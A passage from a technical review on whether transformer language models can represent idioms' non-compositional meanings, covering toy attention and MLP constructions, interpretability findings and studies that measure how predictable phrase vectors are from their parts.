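Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) give a more general version in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, for attention whose weights depend only on position. A single layer of it captures only interactions between two tokens, so each word in the context affects the prediction of a missing word separately. Stacking n such layers and squaring the vectors' entries between them raises the limit to interactions among 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens. Two layers can therefore express an effect on a third word that occurs only when "kick"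 and "bucket" appear together.

Ordinary attention computes its weights from the text, then uses them to combine information from different words. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic separate these two steps with a thought experiment. They run a model that has attention but no MLP layers, record all its attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the scores for the next word are a linear function of the tokens, so an analyst can always break such a model's output for one sentence into a sum of contributions from its words. But another sentence gives different weights and so a different sum. The additive equation above compares four phrases that need not share the same weights, so it no longer applies.

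### A toy example

Suppose vectors have coordinates for "kick", "bucket" and "die", in that order. "Kick" is (1, 0, 0) and "bucket" is (0, 1, 0). "Fill" and "ball" have their own coordinates, so they are 0 on these three. We can ignore "the".

The case that suits Zeng and Bhat best is one in which a head always gives equal weight to the verb and the noun and OV changes nothing. At "bucket" in "kick the bucket", the head's output is then half of "kick" plus half of "bucket", or (0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding the original vector for "bucket" gives (0.5, 1.5, 0), which is a blend of the two literal words with no component towards "die".

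Now add one MLP unit that computes ReLU(kick + bucket − 1.5).

| Phrase | Vector at the noun after attention | kick + bucket − 1.5 | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| kick the bucket | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| fill the bucket | (0, 1.5, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| kick the ball | (0.5, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The unit is active only for the idiom. If W₂ multiplies its output by 2 and adds the result to the "die" coordinate, the vector at "bucket" becomes (0.5, 1.5, 1), while nothing is added to that coordinate for the other two phrases. The blend was enough because it preserved which two words were present, so the unit could respond to their combination.

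This unit is crude. It ignores word order, and it would also fire for a phrase with two buckets and no "kick", or when somebody literally kicks a bucket across a yard. Real models add information about position and have thousands of units in each layer, some of which could respond to words like "yard" and cancel this unit's effect.

Trained networks do contain units of this general kind. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to either of its words in other pairs. Across 21 compounds, it found many individual neurons that separated the compound from the other pairs almost perfectly. A compound can also be detected without a dedicated neuron. The summed activity of three neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated things, picked out "social security" almost perfectly. *JoMA* (2023), a mathematical study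 of how attention and MLP layers learn together, shows how a threshold like the −1.5 could arise. A unit's weights can come to act like a negative constant, which keeps the unit inactive unless the surrounding tokens match a pattern.

### The same effect from attention alone

The toy model can also work without the MLP unit if the attention weights depend on the pair of words. For example, OV can map "kick" to "die" and every other word to zero. Q and K can then give the query at "bucket" a score of 5 against the key for "kick", the query at "ball" a score of −5 against the same key, and every other query-key pair a score of 0.

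In "kick the bucket", the weight on "kick" is e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or about 0.993, so the vector at "bucket" becomes (0, 1, 0.993). In "kick the ball", the weight is about 0.007, so the head adds very little of the "die" vector at "ball". In "fill the bucket", there is no "kick" for OV to turn into "die". The head's output is a weighted average in all three cases, as the equation requires. But it is not an average of word meanings, because OV replaces the literal vector for "kick" with the one for "die", and the weights determine how much of that vector is added.

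A trained model shows the same dependence on pairs. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) multiplied queries from the nouns of four idioms by keys from their verbs, using an attention head in the third layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

| Query from | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
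| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

Each noun's product is highest with the verb of its own idiom. If these are raw products, which the model then divides by √256 = 16 (the head has 256 dimensions), "bucket" gives "kicked" about 4 times as much weight as it would give "hit" and about 23 times as much as "faced". The selectivity has gaps, though. Replacing "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail" only lowered the average product with "kicked" from 72 to 66, so this head would treat "kicked the pail" almost like the idiom. Replacing "kicked" with "booted" or "punched" lowered it to 28. Since two layers have already run by this point, the vectors may also include information from neighbouring words. (The section on where models compute idioms returns to such heads.)

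A single head is limited because it can vary how much weight "kick" gets, but OV turns "kick" into the same vector every time. To handle both "kick the bucket" and "kick the habit", the head would need OV to turn "kick" into a mixture of "die" and "quit", and it would then write both meanings in both phrases. Elhage and colleagues found errors like this in trained one-layer models without MLP layers. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep in" and "bay" more likely after "keep at" must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. They call this a bug, though probably a worthwhile tradeoff for the model overall. Other heads or an MLP layer can correct it.

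*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that attention can even replace MLP layers entirely, for a common family of MLP functions. If a head divides its attention between two tokens with scores z and 0, softmax gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the tokens' values are also z and 0, the head outputs z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. A steeper version, z/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ᶻ), gives about 0.497, 0 and −0.00005 for the three phrases in the toy example, nearly the same as the ReLU unit.

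The construction is impractical because it needs one head for every MLP unit, an extra token and an unusual restriction on which tokens each head can use. It also depends on the residual stream. Huben and Morris contrast it with an earlier result that self-attention without MLP layers or a residual stream quickly makes the vectors at all positions nearly proportional to one another. In that design, repeated averaging would destroy most distinctions between words, idiomatic or not, but no standard language model is built that way.

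### From one idiom to thousands

A sceptic could object that representing one idiom in three dimensions is easy, but English has perhaps 25,000 idioms. Facts pose a similar problem, because nobody can work out the name of a capital city from the words "France" and "capital" alone. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies a task in which a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the arbitrary answer assigned to that pair.

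They prove that a transformer with a single layer can get every answer right. In one of their constructions, attention picks out the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP layer then maps each sum to its answer. The supposed problem, an unweighted sum, therefore doesn't prevent the model from answering correctly. This works even if the vectors are random and contain no information about the answer.

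The number of parameters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the paper's experiments with trained models found the same. At that rate, 25,000 idioms would need only a small share of the parameters in a model with billions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a different solution, in which a subject's vector holds all its possible answers in superposition and the MLP layer selects one. For idioms, the vector for "kick" would already contain a trace of "die", which the rest of the network would use only when "bucket" followed.

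The task about facts only tests pairs that have an answer, whereas a model of English must also avoid assigning a special meaning to "kick the ball" and countless other ordinary pairs. The toy example shows how a threshold can do that for a single idiom, but the theorem doesn't cover doing it for many. Still, the argument from weighted sums was supposed to apply to every transformer, and these constructions are transformers in which a weighted sum leads to a meaning that the words don't predict. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that transformers *cannot* represent idiomatic meaning.

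### Why training might still favour composition

Although a network can be capable of representing idiomatic meanings, several features of language models and their training could make models tend not to learn them, or make those meanings hard to detect.

One reason to expect vectors that look compositional, whatever the model has computed, is that literal meanings stay in the residual stream. Each layer adds to the vector, and as Elhage and colleagues note, information persists unless another layer deletes it. They saw hints that some heads and MLP units do delete information, but a model need not do so for idioms. In the toy example, the final vector at "bucket" is (0.5, 1.5, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.80 to "bucket" and only 0.53 to "die". A researcher who looked for its nearest neighbour would conclude that the model had taken the phrase literally, although a later layer could easily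 read the "die" coordinate.

Compositional rules are also economical, since a single rule for combining verbs with their objects covers millions of phrases, while each idiom needs its own exception. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) studies this contrast with four objects and four possible outputs, which allow 4⁴ = 256 mappings. Of the 24 that give every object a different output, 8 are compositional, meaning that each feature of an object determines its own part of the output. The other 16 are holistic, with no such pattern. The compositional mappings have shorter descriptions, which the work links to faster learning. But a language with idioms is mostly regular with scattered exceptions, and four objects are too few to represent that case.

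The advantage of a shared rule should also shrink as data grows. *Adaptive Joint Learning of Compositional and Non-Compositional Phrase Embeddings* (2016) describes a method that mixes a vector composed from a phrase's words with a separate vector for the whole phrase, and learns how much of each to use. The paper points out that with almost unlimited data, the method would rely on the separate vectors for nearly all phrases, because they can fit the data better. That system was much simpler than a transformer, but the reasoning suggests that composition helps most when a phrase has few examples, as most idioms do.

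Rarity also matters because training reduces the average prediction error, called the loss, and a rare idiom adds little to that average. Suppose a model gives the right words in an idiom about a thousandth of the probability it should, which adds 10 bits of error each time the idiom occurs. If the idiom occurs once in ten million words, the average loss rises by a millionth of a bit per word. All 25,000 idioms at that frequency would together add 0.025 bits per word. That total is worth reducing, but learning one idiom does little to help with the next. Nichani and colleagues prove a related result for arbitrary associations. If a model has too little memory for all of them, its loss is at least proportional to how often the ones beyond its capacity occur, so it does best to store the common ones and leave out the rare ones.

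The usual training task may also do little to teach models what an idiom means. A model can predict "bucket" after "kick the" by memorizing the phrase. Knowing that the phrase means "die" helps it predict later words such as "funeral", but the rest of the passage often makes the death clear anyway. This would explain how a model could complete an idiom perfectly and still represent its meaning poorly, but it is conjecture. Nobody seems to have measured how much learning the figurative meaning improves a model's predictions in training.

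### Evidence from the course of training

Any preference for composition should be visible in the order in which models learn. Rende and colleagues made artificial versions of a collection of simple stories that preserved interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens. They then trained a small BERT-like model on the original stories and tested it on these versions during training. Its error showed little further improvement after about 10,000 training steps on the 3-token version and 30,000 on the 9-token version, but was still falling at 100,000 steps on the 33-token version. A GPT-type model showed the same order. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, likewise reports that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones.

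An idiom isn't especially complex on this scale. When "kick" and "bucket" jointly affect the prediction of "funeral," only three tokens interact, which is close to the bottom of the scale. If a model learns the idiom later than literal meanings, the reason is more likely that the idiom is rare than that it is complex.

A theorem by Nichani and colleagues is closer to the case of idioms. In a simplified version of their fact-learning model, with many more subjects than relations, training passes through a stage in which the model's output depends on the relation but not the subject. When asked for the capital of France, it outputs the capital of a random country. Later it learns the answer for each pair of subject and relation, and its error falls to zero. By analogy, a model might first respond to "bucket" the same way after any verb and only later learn the special meaning of "kick the bucket".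 But applying the theorem to idioms is speculative, because all its facts are equally common and there is no general rule that they could violate.

Even if such a preference exists, self-attention need not be its cause. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared transformers with Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of language model without self-attention. All three kinds first predicted words largely by their overall frequency, then by the preceding word, and then by longer and longer sequences. When the models were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. These results are about predicting the next word rather than representing what a phrase means, but they suggest that the order of learning depends mostly on the task and the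 text. If that holds for idioms too, replacing self-attention would not remove the preference.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks seem to prefer simple patterns only because those patterns are disproportionately common in their data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that the training data determined which of two grammatical rules a model favoured. For idioms, the simplicity of composition and the greater frequency of literal uses would predict much the same errors, so telling the two explanations apart requires comparing idioms with equally rare literal phrases.

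Training settings also affect whether a transformer learns a general rule or memorises its examples. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the outcome on a compositional task depended strongly on the size of the model's initial weights and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) found on a similar task that weight decay affected the outcome only during a short period of training. In both cases the researchers were trying to stop transformers from memorising, which is the opposite of the fault that Zeng and Bhat describe. If self-attention made every phrase compositional, transformers shouldn't need such help to learn a compositional rule.

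*Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about idioms. It compares each model's vector for a sentence containing an idiom with its vector for the same sentence with the idiom paraphrased, using 100 saved stages of training for each of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. It then tests how much the similarity between the two vectors depends on the idiom's frequency, its predictability and its decomposability, meaning how much its individual words contribute to the figurative meaning. All three effects weakened during training, and the effect of decomposability weakened most. One would expect this if the models relied on an idiom's parts at first and gradually learned the whole expression.

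This is weak support, though. The changes were statistically clear but tiny, and the two sentences in each pair share most of their words, which makes their vectors similar from the start. The decomposability scores came from another model, BERT-large, and their correlation with human ratings was only 0.24. Mi and colleagues calculated them by hiding each word of an idiom in turn and adding up how much the similarity to the paraphrase changed, so longer idioms may score higher just because they have more words to hide. "Put someone's heart and soul" scored as unusually decomposable, and "in the saddle" was among the least decomposable.

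## How much of a phrase's vector can be predicted from its parts?

Self-attention doesn't require a model to blend the words of a phrase, but a trained model might do so anyway. We can check by combining the vectors for the two halves of a phrase with a simple formula and measuring how close the result is to the model's vector for the whole phrase. It is fairly close for most phrases. But idioms are a small minority of phrases, so a formula can fit most phrases well regardless of how the model represents idioms.

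### Tree reconstruction error

Liu and Neubig used a measure called tree reconstruction error, which Jacob Andreas had proposed in 2019. Split a phrase x into two parts, a and b. Let r give the model's vector for any piece of text, and let f be a formula that combines two vectors into one. The error for the phrase is

δ(x) = d(r(x), f(r(a), r(b))),

where d is cosine distance. The phrase's syntax tree determines where to split it, hence the name. The researcher chooses a family of formulas and uses the member with the lowest average error over a large set of phrases. The compositionality score of a phrase is 1 − δ, the similarity between its predicted and actual vectors.

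The family of functions has to be limited. If it included every possible function, one of them would reproduce every phrase's vector exactly, even that of "kick the bucket", as long as no two phrases had the same pair of part vectors. The test would then be equivalent to the bare principle of compositionality, which every model satisfies. Liu and Neubig compared six formulas, which they called probes.

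| Probe | Predicted vector for the phrase |
|---|---|
| Addition | r(a) + r(b) |
| Left half only | r(a) |
| Right half only | r(b) |
| Linear | α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) |
| Affine | α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) + β |
| MLP | output of a small three-layer neural network |

The weights α₁ and α₂ are single numbers that stay the same for every phrase. For BERT's start marker, the affine probe gives

r(green eggs and ham) ≈ 12 r(green eggs) + 20 r(and ham) + β.

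Cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, so the weights 12 and 20 matter only relative to each other and to the constant β. The right half of the phrase counts for about 1.7 times as much as the left. The same formula predicts the vector for "kick the bucket" from the vectors for "kick" and "the bucket". If BERT's vector for the idiom were close to its vector for "die", it should be far from that prediction, so we would expect idioms to have large errors.

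The phrases came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts in which linguists marked the structure of each sentence. It supplied 823,000 phrases, most of them short. Liu and Neubig ran each phrase and each half separately, with no sentence around them, through BERT, two of its relatives (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and GPT-2. As the phrase's vector they used either the final-layer vector of the start marker or the average of all final-layer token vectors. (GPT-2 has no start marker, so they used its last token.)

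### Why a similarity of 0.9997 can mean almost nothing

The affine probe scored above 0.9 everywhere on raw similarity and beat even the MLP, which can learn non-linear combinations. But these models' vectors lie close together in a narrow cone, so a prediction can be close to the right vector simply because it is close to all of them.

Liu and Neubig therefore added a control task. They measured the distance from each prediction to the vector of a randomly chosen phrase, and divided the real error by this distance:

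error ratio = (distance to the true vector) / (distance to a random phrase's vector).

A ratio of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means that the prediction is no closer to the right phrase than to any other.

| Vector | Raw similarity, affine | Error ratio, affine | Error ratio, right half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average | 0.907 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| BERT, start marker | 0.932 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
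| RoBERTa, average | 0.990 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, start marker | 0.9995 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa, average | 0.963 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| DeBERTa, start marker | 0.9997 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2, average | 0.998 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The probe predicts DeBERTa's start-marker vectors worst, even though their raw similarity is the highest in the table. These vectors are so alike that a random phrase would also have scored about 0.9997. BERT's averaged vectors have the lowest raw similarity, but a random phrase would have scored only about 0.56, so the probe has captured a good deal about the particular phrase.

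The last column gives more reason to doubt that the probes reveal composition. Predicting the phrase's vector by copying the right part's vector works nearly as well as the affine formula, and equally well for BERT's start marker. This is probably because the right part often contains most of the phrase. One treebank example splits into "he" and "said simultaneously, 'I wish they were emeralds'", so the vector for the second part will resemble the vector for the whole.

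Averaging causes a further problem. Suppose context had no effect and every token always kept the same vector. If a has m tokens and b has n, the averages would satisfy

r(x) = (m r(a) + n r(b)) / (m + n).

An averaged phrase vector is a weighted sum of its two halves, so some of the probe's success with averaged vectors must come from the averaging itself. Start-marker vectors don't have this problem, and the affine probe predicts them less well than averaged vectors in all three models that have a start marker.

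### Model scores and human ratings

To test whether the scores reflect meaning, Liu and Neubig built a set of idioms and ordinary phrases. In earlier collections, frequent phrases tended to have higher compositionality ratings, so a model could match the ratings by tracking frequency. To prevent this, they paired each idiom with phrases that had the same grammatical pattern and a similar frequency. For example, they paired "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three graduate students rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional) and agreed reasonably well.

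The models' scores hardly matched these ratings. Across the eight kinds of vector, the rank correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.19 and was highest for RoBERTa's start marker. Liu and Neubig also took the pairs in which the raters found the idiom less compositional than its partner, and checked whether the model's scores ranked the two in the same order. The order matched for 60% of pairs with RoBERTa's start marker and 46% with BERT's, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

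Liu and Neubig took this as a sign that the models may not distinguish compositional from non-compositional phrases accurately. The score could also be flawed, because much of its variation is unrelated to idiomaticity. For averaged vectors in the treebank, it rises with phrase length (correlations of 0.71 to 0.79), whereas human ratings of the idiom set barely depend on length. Start-marker vectors give low scores to phrases like "the way", which are not idiomatic. The phrases that raters judged least compositional included "gravy train" and "shrinking violet", while the lowest-scoring phrases for RoBERTa's averaged vectors included "advertisement revenue".

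The comparison was also uneven. The raters were told to judge the idiomatic meaning of any phrase that also had a literal one, but the models got the phrase without any context to indicate which meaning applied.

### The same words in a different order

A phrase's vector could be easy to predict from its parts because the model has done little more than list the words. Yu and Ettinger (2020) tested for this in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, using 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. "Average person" scored 0.72 with "ordinary citizen" and 0.26 with "country". The researchers correlated these ratings with the cosine similarity of the phrases' vectors at every layer of five BERT-type models.

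Phrases with similar meanings often share words, so the researchers repeated the test on the 410 pairs that contain the same two words in reverse order. People rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81, but that of "law school" and "school law" at only 0.38. A plain sum of word vectors ignores order, so it would give every one of these pairs a similarity of 1. Miletić and Schulte im Walde report that the correlation with human ratings fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.2. Placing the phrases in sentences helped a little, but the best correlation stayed below 0.3.

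Part of this fall may come from a narrower range of ratings, which tends to lower a correlation. Phrases made of the same words are nearly all somewhat related, so their ratings probably vary less than those of the full set. Many of the reversed phrases, such as "control arms", are also odd.

In their other test, which doesn't depend on a range of ratings, Yu and Ettinger trained a small classifier to recognise paraphrases from the vectors of two phrases. Its accuracy was very high on ordinary pairs but fell to just above the 50% chance level when the two phrases in every pair, paraphrase or not, shared exactly half their words. The drop is surprising, because knowing the individual words should be enough to match "communication infrastructure" with "telecommunications infrastructure" instead of "data infrastructure", as one item required. The classifier may have been poor at using what the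 vectors contained.

In a follow-up, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2021) tried to improve the models' phrase vectors through fine-tuning. They first trained the models to decide whether two sentences with nearly the same words in different orders meant the same thing. The models learned this task, with accuracies of 80% to 91%, but their phrase vectors mostly got no better and often got slightly worse. A classifier could reach 71% accuracy using only the distance a word had moved divided by the length of the longer sentence. Short moves usually preserved the meaning and long ones usually changed it, so a model could do well without understanding either sentence.

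Training on phrases with sentiment labels worked somewhat better. BERT's best correlation on the reversed pairs rose from about 0.2 to about 0.39, mainly because of a sharp peak at the start marker in its fourth layer. Two other models also improved, but RoBERTa got worse. Paraphrase accuracy stayed near chance.

### Newer embedding models

Companies now sell embedding models that, unlike BERT, are trained to produce one good vector per phrase, mainly for use in search. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) compared embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI with BERT, using 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore", "copycat" and "hotdog". They predicted each compound's vector from its two words' vectors by addition and by ridge regression, a linear method in which each number in the prediction can depend on every number in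 both word vectors.

To correct for crowding, they compared these similarities with those of 1,000 random pairs of compounds. The last column below gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of similarities, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1.

| Model | Similarity, addition | Similarity, ridge regression | Divergence from random pairs, ridge regression |
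|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

Here BERT has the highest raw similarity but the weakest result after correction, as DeBERTa's start marker did in Liu and Neubig's test. For the other three models, even plain addition separates the right compound from random ones almost as well as ridge regression does. Nagar and colleagues concluded that those three are highly compositional and that BERT is much less so. However, they took BERT's vectors from the start marker in its last layer, which Yu and Ettinger had already found to represent phrases poorly. BERT might have done better if they had extracted its vectors differently.

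The newer models' scores also agree a little better with people's ratings of how predictable a compound's meaning is. The correlation was 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI and 0.22 for Mistral, against −0.11 for BERT. These correlations are still weak, so a good overall fit leaves most of the difference between transparent and opaque compounds unexplained.

Nagar and colleagues also invented 10,000 compounds, including "zoodough" and "hemnut". With Mistral's model, addition predicted these about as well as the real ones (0.862 against 0.854). They inferred that compositionality comes from the architecture, not the training data, but this doesn't follow, because a model can learn a general way of combining words from its training text and then apply it to a word it has never encountered. Isolating the architecture's effect would require testing a model before training.

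### Layers and training stages

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) did test an untrained model in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, but on sentences rather than phrases. They used 2,458 sentences from a dialogue collection, each with three or four labels such as "location", "theater name" and "genre". They averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same set of labels, learned one vector per label, and tried to predict the average for an unseen set by adding its labels' vectors. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels among the sentences.

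The next table gives their similarities for BERT at several stages of training. The last column is the real distance divided by the shuffled distance, similar to Liu and Neubig's error ratio.

| Training steps | Similarity, real labels | Similarity, shuffled labels | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.98 |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.48 |
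| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.51 |

Before training, the real labels do no better than shuffled ones, so the architecture alone doesn't produce this additive structure. The structure seems to form early in training and then change little. Guo and colleagues describe compositionality as rising steadily during training. The raw similarity does mostly rise after step 20,000, but the shuffled baseline rises with it, and the ratio between the two stays around 0.5.

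The same correction shrinks the drop that Guo and colleagues found between layers. In a six-layer sentence-embedding model, similarity fell from 0.94 in the fifth layer to 0.78 in the last, which they attributed to specialisation for the model's task. The shuffled baseline fell even further, from 0.83 to 0.49. The ratio of distances rose only from 0.34 to 0.44, so prediction does get worse in the last layer, but by much less than it appears from the raw similarities.

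Results also differ between models. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, added the vectors of two word pieces, such as "li" and "mit", rotated the sums to best align them with whole-word vectors, and checked whether the nearest whole word was the right one ("limit"). This worked well across most layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. In two Llama 3 models, it failed beyond the input layer when the pieces were fed in separately, but worked well in the middle layers when they were fed in together. A test that feeds in each part alone, as Liu and Neubig's does, could therefore miss additive structure that appears only in context.

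### One rule for every compound, or many local ones

All these tests apply the same formula to every phrase. *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy* (Shen and Baayen, 2026) compared that approach with one based on similar compounds, using static vectors rather than a transformer's for about 42,000 Mandarin words.

The method can be illustrated with English. To predict "snowman", take the other compounds that begin with "snow", subtract the second word's vector from each ("snowball" minus "ball", "snowstorm" minus "storm"), and average the differences. The result, d₁, is the typical contribution of "snow" at the start of a compound. Compounds that end in "man" give d₂ in the same way. If s₁ and s₂ are the vectors for "snow" and "man", the prediction is

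½[(s₁ + d₁) + (s₂ + d₂)].

Shen and Baayen counted a prediction as correct if the right compound's vector was the one most similar to it. On compounds held out from training, the analogy method was right 17% of the time and a single linear map 16%. On the training compounds, analogy was ahead by 26 percentage points, but part of that lead is automatic. If neither part of a compound occurs in any other compound, d₁ is just the compound's own vector minus s₂, and d₂ is that vector minus s₁. The other terms then cancel, so the formula returns the vector it was supposed to predict. Around 90% of the parts of four-character words occur in only one compound, and for those words analogy scored 99% in training but 69% on held-out words.

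Local patterns may thus be slightly better than one global rule, at least in static vectors. They could help with compounds whose parts shift their meaning in a regular way. They help little with an opaque idiom, because the phrases most like "kick the bucket" in form, such as "kick the ball", have nothing to do with dying. The 17% figure is for retrieval, which is a stricter test than similarity because a prediction can be close to the right vector and still be closer to a wrong one.

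### Why the verdicts differ

Liu and Neubig found that phrase vectors are fairly predictable from their parts, while Yu and Ettinger found little evidence of composition. These results are compatible because they define composition differently. If a phrase's vector mostly reflects which words are present, it is easy to predict by adding the word vectors, but it can't be used to tell "law school" from "school law". For idioms, both findings suggest that the vector mostly reflects the literal words.

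The disagreement about BERT has a more practical explanation. Its phrase vectors look highly predictable in Liu and Neubig's results, which are averages over phrases of many lengths, and poorly predictable in Nagar and colleagues' test, which uses the start marker's vector for single compounds. The parts in Guo and colleagues' study are not words, so we learn little about how the model builds the phrase "science fiction" from knowing that a sentence's vector is roughly the sum of "location" and "genre".

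A model's vectors can also look compositional when its answers do not. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested twelve versions of Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2. One task was to recognise that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not. Simple measurements on the models' internal vectors were above chance throughout, but accuracy on the task ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger versions often did worse than smaller ones. These models are old and small by current standards, but the gap still matters for method because researchers cannot infer from a vector's geometry how the model will use it.

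### What a good fit shows about idioms

Zeng and Bhat argued that phrase vectors are compositional overall. This is roughly true of the models tested here if "compositional" means that a simple formula predicts a good part of the vector, but "overall" is harder to justify.

Suppose that one treebank phrase in a hundred is an idiom, which is only a guess, and that ordinary phrases have an error ratio of 0.20. If the model turned every idiom into a literal blend, the average would stay at 0.20. If it gave every idiom a vector that its parts didn't predict at all, with a ratio of 1, the average would be

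0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208.

Total failure and the greatest possible departure from the literal words differ by 0.008, about the same as the difference between the affine probe and copying the right half in BERT's averages. We can learn how a model treats idioms only by comparing scores for individual idioms with scores for well-matched ordinary phrases.

Even for a single idiom, a good fit doesn't show that the figurative meaning is missing. In the toy example from the discussion of self-attention, the final vector for "kick the bucket" was (0.5, 1.5, 1), where the last coordinate stands for "die". A purely literal blend would be (0.5, 1.5, 0). Their cosine similarity is √(2.5/3.5), or about 0.85. If both vectors also had a fourth coordinate of 5, to imitate the direction that all of a model's vectors share, the similarity would rise to √(27.5/28.5), or about 0.98, even though the "die"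 coordinate hadn't changed.

A bad fit is just as ambiguous. The formula may fail because the model has represented an idiom as a unit, because the phrase is short, or because it begins with "the". The error measures only how far the vector for "kick the bucket" is from the prediction, not whether it has moved towards "die" or somewhere irrelevant. Finding that out requires comparing the idiom's vector with those of expressions that mean the same thing.

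## Do models place idioms near expressions that mean the same?

Most of the models that researchers have tested, nearly all from 2023 or earlier, don't place idioms such as "see red" close to expressions that mean the same, such as "fly off the handle" and "become angry". They tend to place idioms closer to phrases that share their words or grammar. It's unclear how much of this is specific to idioms, because some of the same models also handle literal text poorly. An idiom's vector can also contain its meaning and still lie closer to its literal words, so distance alone doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the meaning.

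### Sorting idioms into meaning groups

To test their hypothesis, Zeng and Bhat gave each of 1,480 idioms a single BART vector, averaged over sentences that used it figuratively (a mean of 22 per idiom). The nearest neighbours of three idioms show the problem.

| Idiom | Three nearest idioms in BART |
|---|---|
| see red | see the light; see stars; go down like a lead balloon |
| quick as a flash | flash in the pan; keen as mustard; thin as a rake |
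| in the final analysis | in the long run; in the works; in light of |

Better matches were available, since the collection also included "fly off the handle" and "at the end of the day".

To put a number on this, they sorted 129 idioms by hand into 20 groups with clearly different meanings, such as "death", "anger/upset" and "success". Two people checked the groups. A clustering program then sorted the same idioms into 20 clusters using only their vectors. Zeng and Bhat scored the result by its homogeneity,

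h = 1 − H(group | cluster) / H(group).

H(group) is the uncertainty about which meaning group an idiom belongs to, and H(group | cluster) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its cluster. The score is 1 if every cluster contains idioms from only one group. BART's vectors scored 0.45. For comparison, Zeng and Bhat converted the idioms' dictionary definitions into vectors with MPNet, a model trained to represent sentences. Those vectors scored 0.68.

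BART's vectors may group idioms by meaning hardly better than chance, which is worse than Zeng and Bhat's interpretation of the 0.45 homogeneity score suggests. They took it to mean that fewer than half of the idioms in each cluster share a meaning, but homogeneity isn't a percentage, and even random clusters score well above 0. A cluster of six idioms can contain at most six of the 20 meaning groups, so knowing an idiom's cluster always removes some uncertainty about its group. Randomly assigning the 129 idioms to 20 clusters of nearly equal size would give a score of about 0.43, or somewhat less if the clusters varied in size.

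More than half of the gap between 0.45 and 0.68 comes from the difference between the two models rather than from the idioms. When Zeng and Bhat made vectors for the definitions with BART, these scored only 0.55. The definitions are ordinary literal text, so non-compositional meaning can't explain BART's lower score on them.

The remaining 0.10 is the gap between idioms and definitions within BART, and part of it may come from wording. Definitions of similar idioms probably share words such as "angry", which would help a model that only matched words, while idioms such as "see red" and "fly off the handle" have no words in common. A fairer control would use literal phrases about as rare as the idioms, sorted into the same meaning groups and averaged in the same way. If BART also failed to place literal phrases with similar meanings near each other, its poor results on idioms would be part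 of a general weakness with phrases.

### "Eager beaver" and "restless rodent"

Another test uses only one expression and a few replacements for it. Garcia, Kramer Vieira and colleagues built such a test from noun compounds (*Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models*, 2021). The test was later extended by He and colleagues, from the same group, to 32,200 sentences (19,600 English and 12,600 Portuguese). It covers 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds, from transparent ones like "research project" to opaque ones like "gravy train". Each appears in three sentences from real texts and in neutral sentences like "This is an eager beaver".

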